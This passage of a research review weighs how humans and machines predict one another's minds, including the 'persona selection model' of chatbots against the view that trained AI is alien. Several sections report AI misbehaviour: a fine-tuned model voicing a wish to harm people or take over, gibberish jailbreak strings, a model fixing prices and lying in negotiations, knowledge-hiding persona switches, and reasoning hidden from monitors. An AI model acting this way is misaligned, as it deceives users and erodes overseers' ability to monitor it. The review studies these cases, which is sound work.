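Most of the experimental evidence comes from neural networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared which items each model placed closest together. Better language models produced groupings that more closely matched those of the vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale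 from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counted as strong alignment.

Rishi Jha and colleagues reported more impressive agreement in 2025. Text models represent each passage as a long list of numbers, and the lists from two models normally look unrelated. They learned to translate one model's lists into another's without any examples of the same passage represented by both models. The best translations had a similarity of 0.92 to the real lists, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. This would be very unlikely to work unless the models arranged passages in similar ways.

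In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common measures of similarity between networks tend to rise as the networks get larger, even when the networks have nothing in common. After the researchers corrected for this, most of the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Vision and language models still matched to some extent in which items were close neighbours.

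Comparisons between networks and people are more relevant to predicting a human seller, and the results are mixed. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) had language models pick the odd one out from millions of sets of three objects. People could recognise most of the features that explained the models' choices, and the objects fell into categories much like human ones. Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) found that image-recognition networks relied more than people did on how objects look and less on what the objects are. Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) found that language models sorted words into roughly the same categories as people did, but were poor at capturing which members of a category people find typical. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

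Broad categories therefore seem to carry over better than fine distinctions, though even this may not apply to every kind of mind. The networks learned from photographs people took and text people wrote, so they may agree with one another and with us because of that data rather than because the structure of the world leads learners to those concepts.

Agents that share a concept may still feel differently about what it refers to. *Against empathy-by-default*, another online essay, responds to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who suggested that a mind will represent its own experiences and other people's in similar ways, and will therefore tend to value both. The essay accepts that the representations overlap but denies that the mind must therefore value both. Tofu and feta look alike and can both be picked up with a fork, but liking one doesn't make an adult like the other. Similarly, you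 use much the same concept of tofu when you think about Ahmed eating it as when you think about eating it yourself, but only your own meal fills you up, and your brain soon learns the difference. The seller and the purchasing program could likewise have the same concept of a worn clutch and the same estimate of what it costs to replace, though only the seller would be embarrassed at having hidden one.

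## How well people predict minds unlike their own

If people use their own minds as models of others, their predictions should get worse as the other mind gets less like theirs. How well autistic and non-autistic people predict each other is a fairly gentle test of this, since both have human brains and usually speak the same language.

### Autistic and non-autistic people

Psychologists long treated autistic people's social difficulties as a weakness in understanding other minds. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that non-autistic people also misread autistic people, and he called this mutual misunderstanding the double empathy problem.

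In 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues tested how well non-autistic people interpret autistic people's reactions. They filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four events, such as a joke or a long wait. Non-autistic viewers then guessed which event had caused each reaction, and they guessed better when the person on film was not autistic. Other viewers rated the autistic people as equally expressive as the non-autistic people for three of the four events, so the autistic people were reacting visibly, but not in the way the viewers expected.

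Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) studied conversation using a version of the game of telephone. A researcher told a story to the first person in a chain of eight, who retold it to the second, and so on. All-autistic and all-non-autistic chains lost details at about the same rate, but mixed chains lost them faster. If autism simply made people worse at communicating, the all-autistic chains should have done worst. However, the experiment had only nine chains, with 72 participants in total.

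In 2025 Crompton and colleagues published a larger version of the study, with 311 participants, which did not replicate the original result. They had expected the mixed chains to lose more of the story again, but all three kinds of chain passed on about the same amount.

The two lines of research are compatible. Someone who retells a story puts everything the listener needs into words, so the listener hardly has to model the speaker's mind. Sheppard's viewers saw only a reaction and had to work out what would make a person react that way. The evidence that people misread one another across this difference is therefore stronger for silent reactions than for speech, though it comes from studies that are much smaller than they should be.

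### A dog's guilty look

A dog differs from its owner in brain, body and senses, and can't explain itself. Many owners still believe they can tell from a dog's lowered head and averted eyes that it knows it has done something wrong.

Alexandra Horowitz, who studies dog cognition, tested this in 2009 with 14 dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. The dog got the treat in only some trials. Horowitz also varied what the owners believed when they came back, so that some scolded a dog that had obeyed.

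In an experiment, dogs that had eaten a forbidden treat looked no guiltier than dogs that hadn't. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and scolding had the largest effect on dogs that had done nothing wrong. This shows that the look is a response to the owner and not a sign of a misdeed, but it doesn't rule out that dogs feel guilt.

An owner who sees a dog's guilty look and concludes that it stole the treat is inferring the cause of the behaviour from an assumption that holds for people. The mistake is hard to notice in ordinary life because owners mostly scold dogs that have misbehaved, so misbehaviour predicts the look about as well as scolding does. It took an experiment that separated the two to show that the dogs were responding to the scolding.

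The same problem is worse with language models. They learned to write from human text, so they fluently produce human signs of regret, confidence and understanding, whatever is happening inside them.

### Guessing what a language model can do

People judge what a stranger can do from a few examples. An interviewer who has just watched an applicant solve a calculus problem won't ask them to add fractions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines what happens when people judge language models this way.

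They use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule by which a person predicts one answer after seeing another. They write it as b(*x* | *x*′, *f*), the probability a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered question *x*′.

The way people generalize from a model's answers can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But someone who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with single-variable problems too, so a larger share of the answers they rely on will be wrong.

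Vafa and colleagues measured the function by asking people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to revise it. On new pairs BERT scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, so people's generalisations were fairly regular. Its predictions also suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

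Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the performance of eight models. A model scored higher when people were confident in the answers it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best (0.569) for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50 per cent likely to be right. For a user who insists on 99 per cent, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. GPT-4 then scored worst (0.379), and a small model called Alpaca scored best (0.392). The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

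That conclusion rests on a small difference. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. The scores imply that people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60 per cent chance of correctly answering the questions each model got wrong, with only a point or two between the models. Chance could explain that gap, because the researchers used 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates in place of people's real beliefs. The results do show that people failed to foresee the mistakes of any of the eight models, all of which are now long out of date.

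One of those models, Llama-2 70B, correctly answered which position a footballer called Claire was playing after several teammates had swapped places, but got an almost identical question about Alice wrong. Current models still make such mistakes, but much less often.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test made of questions that people find easy but that at least one model had got wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The final test has 136 sets of four closely related questions. The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four questions correctly four times each in only 86 per cent of the sets.

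You would expect a person who got one of four such questions wrong to have trouble with the other three. For the models, one failure was only a weak sign of others. When one of the twelve best models failed a question in a set, it usually failed only that one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models answered that question wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three in 11 of 324 tries combined.

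People did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on questions about pictures, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but easily counted objects in a picture, one of the models' weakest skills.

The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions may have exaggerated this contrast. Every question had to stump at least one model, and a logic puzzle that does so is probably tricky for people too. The human scores also include questions that the researchers later dropped. But among the questions they kept, those that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than those that at least one tester missed.

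So a user who asks "would I find this hard?" learns very little about where a model will fail. A user who skipped that question and assumed that the best models would manage every easy task would still be right about 97 per cent of the time on this test. The exceptions matter most to someone who needs the same task done correctly thousands of times.

### Machine opponents and companions

Predicting what a model will choose differs from predicting whether it will answer correctly. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a game in which the player whose guess is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Each student played in a group of three, first against other students and later against the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude.

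The students' average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots. The share who guessed 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4 to 15 per cent. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the chatbots, six said the chatbots could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate, so that everyone would choose the same number and share the prize. Students who had solved a simpler version of the game were more likely to guess 0 against the chatbots, so some of them may have assumed that the chatbots would reason as they did.

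In fact both chatbots had chosen 50, the average guess of players who pick at random. ChatGPT even justified its choice by referring to the centipede game, which is a different game. The students had greatly overestimated their opponents, but this didn't hurt their results, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. A guess of 0, for example, lowers the target to about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. People can keep a mistaken model of another agent for a long time if acting on it still wins.

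The students may have guessed lower on average against the chatbots simply because they always faced them last and had thought about the game for longer by then. When the researchers excluded the one session that began with the three-player game against people, the difference between the averages was no longer statistically significant, although the increase in guesses of 0 stayed about the same size. The chatbots were also early versions, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, so the result does not show how well people would predict a current model.

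Many people now write the instructions that give a chatbot its personality. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They compared these predictions with measurements of the model's internal activity. For each trait, they had found a direction in that activity that separated, for example, empathetic responses from unempathetic ones, and they measured how far each participant's instructions pushed the model in that direction.

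The participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They overestimated empathy, encouragement and honesty, and underestimated sycophancy. But their predictions correlated with the measurements for every trait, so people who expected a more empathetic chatbot tended to get one.

The correlations are more trustworthy than the errors. To say that people overestimated empathy, Karny and colleagues had to put 0-to-10 ratings and neural network measurements on the same scale, and they accept that this may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were. They also measured activity in a small Llama model, not what the chatbot went on to say. Half the participants saw a chart of the measurements before they chatted. The chart didn't make them more confident about predicting unintended behaviour or change how they revised their instructions, but they ended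 up trusting the chatbot more than the others did.

### The case for treating a chatbot as a character

Suppose the van's buyer is a chatbot that handles purchases for a delivery company. It writes politely, says it is worried about the gearbox and thanks the seller for being patient. The seller could try to imagine being this buyer, or could decide that it has no mind to imagine.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pre-training. In much of the text, people speak, argue and tell stories, and representing what they believe and want helps the model predict what they will say next. In post-training, developers train the model further on conversations between a user and an assistant.

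In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compare a language model to an author. In pre-training, the model learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that persona. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, but that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the language model itself. Similarly, a reader can predict what a character in a novel will do without knowing anything about the novelist's brain.

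On this view, self-emulation could work for predicting a machine whose architecture is nothing like a brain's. The seller would be imagining a conscientious purchasing assistant, a kind of person they know how to imagine, rather than a neural network.

The persona selection model also says how training should change the Assistant. For any response that developers reward, ask what sort of character would have given it, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. This is close to inverse planning, with personas in place of goals:

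P(persona | response) ∝ P(response | persona) × P(persona)

Imagining what kind of person would write a model's training examples helps explain some puzzling experiments. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code for users who had asked for ordinary code, and the model began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, though the code was the same. Someone who slips a vulnerability into your program unasked may well be malicious, but someone who supplies one on request is only following instructions. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

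These explanations are weaker evidence because they came after the results. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the first model had stayed friendly, someone could have said that the persona selection model predicted this too. The bird result is harder to dismiss, because it is hard to think of modern people who use nineteenth-century bird names and would also get the number of states wrong.

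Other evidence comes from chatbots that describe themselves as human. Claude has explained why people crave sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Its developers probably didn't train it to say this, but a human shopkeeper might say something similar.

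Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside models that appear when a model reads about people being sycophantic or sarcastic. When they strengthened these patterns, the Assistant became sycophantic or sarcastic too. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in a model's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may recognise patterns a model learned from human text more easily than patterns it learned later, so their search may be biased towards evidence that the Assistant is human-like.

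Anthropic relies on similar reasoning when it trains Claude. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because the company expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. The developer's expectation isn't independent evidence that Claude reasons this way.

### Where the character breaks down

Language models sometimes make mistakes no educated person would make, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare this to a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the error or may not have known the right answer. Either way, the author was trying to write a believable character. On this account, the Assistant's intentions are human-like, but the language model may not be able to carry them out as a human would.

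The errors that Kelly and colleagues recorded therefore limit how much the persona selection model can help a predictor, but they don't refute it. For example, a seller who imagines a conscientious assistant may correctly predict that it will read the service history before making an offer, but not that it will miscount the previous owners.

Some cases are harder to explain by treating the model as a character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 privately worked out that it does, told the user that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who is knowledgeable and one who says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Certain strings of near-gibberish can also make a model comply with harmful requests, although no sensible character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues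 regard these strings as exploiting bugs in the language model, much as alcohol changes how a person acts. A chatbot that has to repeat one word many times may eventually produce text that resembles its training data and shows no trace of the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and describe several possibilities. At one extreme, the language model is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and only the Assistant has goals. At the other extreme, the language model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. People often draw this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask.

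A model that has learned when to switch personas falls between these cases. Suppose it can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone mentions the Olympics. In the second case, users would get a false impression of what the system knows, although neither character lies. Somebody who tried to detect the deception by imagining a liar's state of mind would be looking for a state of mind that neither character has.

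One experiment counts against the idea that a chatbot is still purely a predictor of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's message that stopped just before the result of a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, Claude would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, Claude would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. A good predictor of text should give both outcomes about the same probability, and the model typically did so before post-training, across many variants of the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. The Assistant's preferences had affected a sentence that the user was supposed to be writing. Either the language model has acquired these preferences, or the Assistant's traits affect how the model simulates other characters.

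Marks and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that the persona explains most of a chatbot's behaviour. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the model already has, and adapting an existing persona is probably easier than building a new kind of agent. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more trial-and-error training on language models. Programs that learned chess and Go this way, with no human examples, became superhuman without a persona. Marks and colleagues noticed no decline in the usefulness of their account during 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially, but they think it could decline later.

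### The case that trained systems are alien

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a model's human-like outputs are little evidence of human-like motives. Developers adjust billions of numbers in the model until its outputs score well, without designing its motives, and many different sets of motives could produce the same outputs. A model could learn to sound human without having human motives, much as an actor can learn to portray every drunk in a bar without getting drunk.

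Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sweet, energy-rich food helped them do so. It produced people who like sweetness itself and went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Nobody could easily have predicted sucralose from the way natural selection shaped us. Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained AI systems to end up with equally strange preferences, which will become obvious only when the systems have options they didn't have in training.

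Yudkowsky's earlier essay *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023) made the related point that predicting a text can require different abilities from writing it. The internet probably contains a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicted it perfectly would have to factor each product, which is far harder. A system that becomes good at predicting people may therefore not work the way people do.

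The philosopher William MacAskill objects to the analogy with evolution because developers can do things that natural selection couldn't, such as testing a system in unusual situations and retraining it if they don't like the results. In *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil complain that the theory can't be tested in time. If a model behaves well, defenders of the theory can say that its alien motives haven't affected its behaviour yet, so no amount of good behaviour counts against the theory. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. Two agents can make the same choices in every situation observed so far and differ in the next, as the speed-seeker and the perverse price-seeker do.

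Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, addresses the separate question of how human-like an AI's motives have to be for it to be safe. A system could want things that no person wants and still do as it is told whenever it matters. Similarly, the seller could easily predict an alien buyer that always accepts the cheapest reliable van, even if its motives were unlike a person's.

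The philosopher Gregory Currie has argued that we cannot empathise with ChatGPT. That follows if empathy means sharing a feeling and ChatGPT has none. But Yudkowsky's narrower kind of empathy, in which people use their own brains to predict someone, doesn't require that the one being predicted feel anything. Audiences have a good idea of how Hamlet will react to the king, even though Hamlet is fictional and feels nothing. Whether this works for a chatbot depends on how closely its behaviour follows that of the character it plays.

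### What each view predicts

The persona selection model and the alien view lead to different predictions about what happens when developers train a trait in one setting. Under the persona selection model, post-training changes a character, so the change should also show up in other settings, just as a person who becomes more honest with customers will probably be more honest with colleagues. The change may be limited to situations that resemble the training if post-training only shapes outputs, as the alien view holds.

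*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives some support to the second prediction. Lindsey, who also co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. With the insecure code, by contrast, a narrow change had broad effects. The persona selection model could still explain this if the language model learned something narrower about the Assistant, such as that it is candid when users ask about their health. But a seller would then have to learn the Assistant's character one context at a time, and imagining a generally candid person would give wrong predictions outside those contexts.

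Poor generalisation also isn't by itself evidence for alien goals, because a system with a single strange goal should pursue it consistently across contexts, whereas a collection of narrow habits needn't add up to a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares's most distinctive prediction is that once systems become much more capable and can choose from options that nobody trained them on, their behaviour will depart sharply from anything a human character would do. The persona selection model predicts that the same character will persist in the new situation. According to the switching model, if developers reward a chatbot for keeping users talking, it may learn to change personality whenever a user loses interest, and so pursue a goal that none of its characters has.

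The views also imply different responses to a buyer that misbehaves. In a simulation described by Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with competing sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. A seller who had imagined a polite assistant would not have expected this. On the persona view, the seller should have imagined a different character, such as an ambitious trader with a profit target, who might also lie about having a cheaper offer elsewhere. On the alien view, no choice of character is safe, so the seller should verify every claim the buyer makes.

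Asking the buyer to explain its reasoning may not settle which view is right. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to examine the models' internal activity directly, partly to look for misaligned behaviour that the models never put into words.

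## How well machines predict people

Suppose the purchasing program now has to predict the van's seller, whose human brain is unfamiliar hardware to the program. The program could use self-emulation (running its own decision-making on the seller's situation) or a surrogate model fitted to records of what people do. Researchers compared these methods in games before language models could predict people more generally.

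### Agents that expect a copy of themselves

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Both earn the same reward for each soup, so each does better by anticipating the other.

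Some of the agents learned by self-play, practising only with copies of themselves. They made no explicit predictions, but their strategies worked only if the partner behaved as they would, which comes close to self-emulation. Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to imitate people, using about 16 recorded games for each kitchen, and then trained other agents to cook with it.

The self-play agents played very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for the human to serve soup from it while the human filled the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk the same way round, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

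Self-play had already produced programs that beat human experts at games such as Go, where the same false expectation does little harm because a program that expects perfect play gains when its opponent makes a mistake. In a shared task, a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an agent heads for a joint reward of 8 but gets 1 because its partner turns the wrong way.

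Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. Teams earned significantly more when the agent had trained with the surrogate than when it had trained by self-play (p = 0.01). However, the researchers had excluded 41 games in which people did nothing, stopped early or deliberately got in the way. With those games included, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The surrogate also predicted people very poorly in two of the five kitchens, which Carroll and colleagues blame for the agents' weaker results there.

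They also considered another explanation, that practising with any erratic partner makes an agent more adaptable, whether or not the partner resembles a person. They doubted it, but suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) supports that suggestion. It trained agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, and these agents cooperated with people better than agents that had practised with a variety of partners.

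Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both partners and environments in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six agents by self-play in many kitchens, saved copies from early, middle and late in training, and trained a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent then cooked with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen, and scored significantly higher than five earlier methods. None of the five used a model fitted to people, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from human data.

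The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which requires anticipating the partner. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported. It needed no human data for this because its practice partners varied in skill, as people do.

People also have preferences that an agent's practice partners may lack. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. One agent had practiced only with partners that pursued the game's own rewards, so it had not learned that a cook might simply prefer tomatoes. It added onions to the tomato soup and spoiled it.

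### Thinking less doesn't make an engine human

Chess programs built to win have played better than people for decades, but they predict people's moves less accurately than a program trained on human games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this on games from the website Lichess, using about 500,000 positions for each of nine skill levels. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, chose the same move as the person 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Leela, which learned by self-play, matched at most 46 per cent of moves. Their own program, Maia, which has a neural network much like Leela's but learned from human games, matched up to 52.9 per cent.

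McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how many moves ahead the chess program Stockfish could look, which made it easier to beat but no more human. The strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players. People make different mistakes from the ones Stockfish makes when it stops early, so a strong program that runs itself with less effort doesn't get a good model of a weaker player. Vinge's principle is that a weaker player can't foresee all of a stronger player's moves, and these results show that a stronger player can also fail to foresee a weaker one's.

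Maia is a surrogate model with nine versions, each trained on 12 million games by players of similar skill. Each version was most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did.

Maia, the chess program that best matched people's moves, does not look ahead, although people do. It picks the move that seems most natural in the position, and its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when the researchers made it search through possible continuations.

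In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that Maia-3 matches 57.1 per cent of human moves on a test where the original Maia matches 51.6 per cent. They also put the same architecture into Leela, which became more than 100 rating points stronger. The same design can therefore learn to imitate people or to play better than they do, depending on what it trains on. Information about the clock and earlier moves also improves prediction. *Otter* (2026), which uses both, matches 55.2 per cent of moves on its own test, against 47.6 per cent for a version given only the position. No program could reach 100 per cent from the position and the players' ratings alone, because equally skilled people often choose different moves.

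### A language model trained on psychology experiments

A model built to predict chess moves can't predict a van sale, but a language model might, because it can take in any situation that someone can describe in words. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They built it by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The data describe each experiment in text, including what the participant saw and which key they pressed, and Centaur predicts the next key.

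Even a critical commentary, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, credits the model with predicting people better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Centaur also predicted people it had not trained on, and still predicted people well when Binz and colleagues changed an experiment's cover story or structure. In one test, it predicted human players correctly 64 per cent of the time and artificial players 35 per cent of the time, and people in the original experiment had shown the same pattern. A good emulator of people may therefore share their difficulty predicting unfamiliar minds.

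A person's next choice can be easy to predict. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the payout rates swap after 50 rounds. The rule "same as last time" predicts most of the person's choices, because people mostly stay with a machine that pays. But a program that played by this rule would never switch machines, even after the rates swapped.

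In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In some runs it never switched after the swap, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The original Llama model was worse at predicting the next choice but switched more convincingly. This comparison was with a simulated learner, not with people. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted their individual choices about as well as a specialist model did, but didn't show this pattern when it played alone.

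A purchasing program that waits for each of the seller's replies needs to predict only one step at a time. To plan a whole negotiation in advance, it has to run its model of the seller forward, and small errors can compound.

Other critics suspect that Centaur hardly uses the information it is given about a task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted people much better than the cognitive models did. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They deleted the instructions entirely, or replaced them with an order to press J every time, and Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on all four. When they deleted everything except the keys that people had pressed, Centaur outperformed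 the cognitive models on two.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. The order to press J is weak evidence for this. Centaur is meant to predict the participants, and the record showed them pressing other keys, so a good predictor would have predicted that they would ignore the order. The test with only the keys is stronger evidence. In two tasks, habits such as how often people repeat a key were enough to predict their choices better than a theory of how they make the decision. Predicting from such habits is statistical extrapolation, like predicting from the dealer's records of past sales. But Centaur did predict significantly better with the original text, so it must have been using some of what the researchers deleted.

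### Groups and individuals

If 60 of every 100 sellers would accept an offer, a program that gives each seller a 60 per cent chance of accepting predicts the group's acceptance rate exactly but cannot identify which sellers will accept. Many impressive results for language models concern groups, but a negotiator needs to predict one person.

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched about 69 per cent of a person's answers. When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get a score of 85 per cent. When the model was given only a few facts about each person, such as age, race and political views, it scored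 71 per cent, so most of the score came from traits that each person shares with many others.

Tests of "digital twins", language models that each represent a particular person, have produced less favourable results. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built twins of about 2,000 people from their answers to some 500 questions. The twins were about 72 per cent accurate on questions they hadn't seen, compared with about 82 per cent for people repeating their own answers. But in 19 further studies by Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented averaged only about 0.2. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's.

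These results are compatible because accuracy and correlation measure different things. A twin can be fairly accurate by giving the answer most people would give. Correlation measures how well the twin predicts a person's differences from other people, and the twins mostly failed to predict those differences. For a rough comparison, the couples in the experiment by Eyal and colleagues predicted only about a quarter of each other's ratings exactly, but the questions and scales were different.

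Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, had five language models and a group of human raters predict how users of programs for quitting smoking or improving their well-being would respond to, for example, feedback from a person. The models and raters had only a few facts about each type of user, such as how confident the user was. The models did about as well as the raters, and both did worse than predictions based on real users' behaviour.

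More data about one person improves predictions a little. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) models individuals across several psychological tasks. Its loss was lower than Centaur's in all 13 comparisons, but the largest improvement was equivalent to giving the person's actual choice about 9 per cent more probability. In chess, *Matilda* (2026) describes an earlier method that adds 4 or 5 percentage points to Maia's accuracy for one player but needs at least 5,000 of that player's games. A later method needs only about 20. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) found that adjusting Maia-2 to particular players raised its average accuracy by 0.5 per cent. These systems seem to predict a person mainly from what similar people do.

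### Expecting people to be rational

People choosing between gambles often pass up the one that would pay more on average. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 such problems. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The error figures imply that GPT-4o's predictions departed from the rule in about 3 per cent of cases, and people's choices in about 26 per cent.

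The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

Liu and colleagues suggest that editors have removed many human mistakes from the text that models learn from. Another possibility is that GPT-4o makes an egocentric error, working out the better gamble and predicting that people would choose it too. Its choices were almost as rational as its predictions when the researchers told it to choose in place of a participant. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but no more accurate, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities completely.

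People also mistakenly assume that others choose sensibly. In a second task, people and models saw somebody's choice and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because both treated the choice as sensible. Human judges who share a model's mistake can therefore think it understands people very well.

More recent models still follow expected value closely in their own choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had models choose between a gamble and a sure amount. The table shows how often they took the gamble.

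| Model | Gamble worth more on average | Gamble worth less | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |

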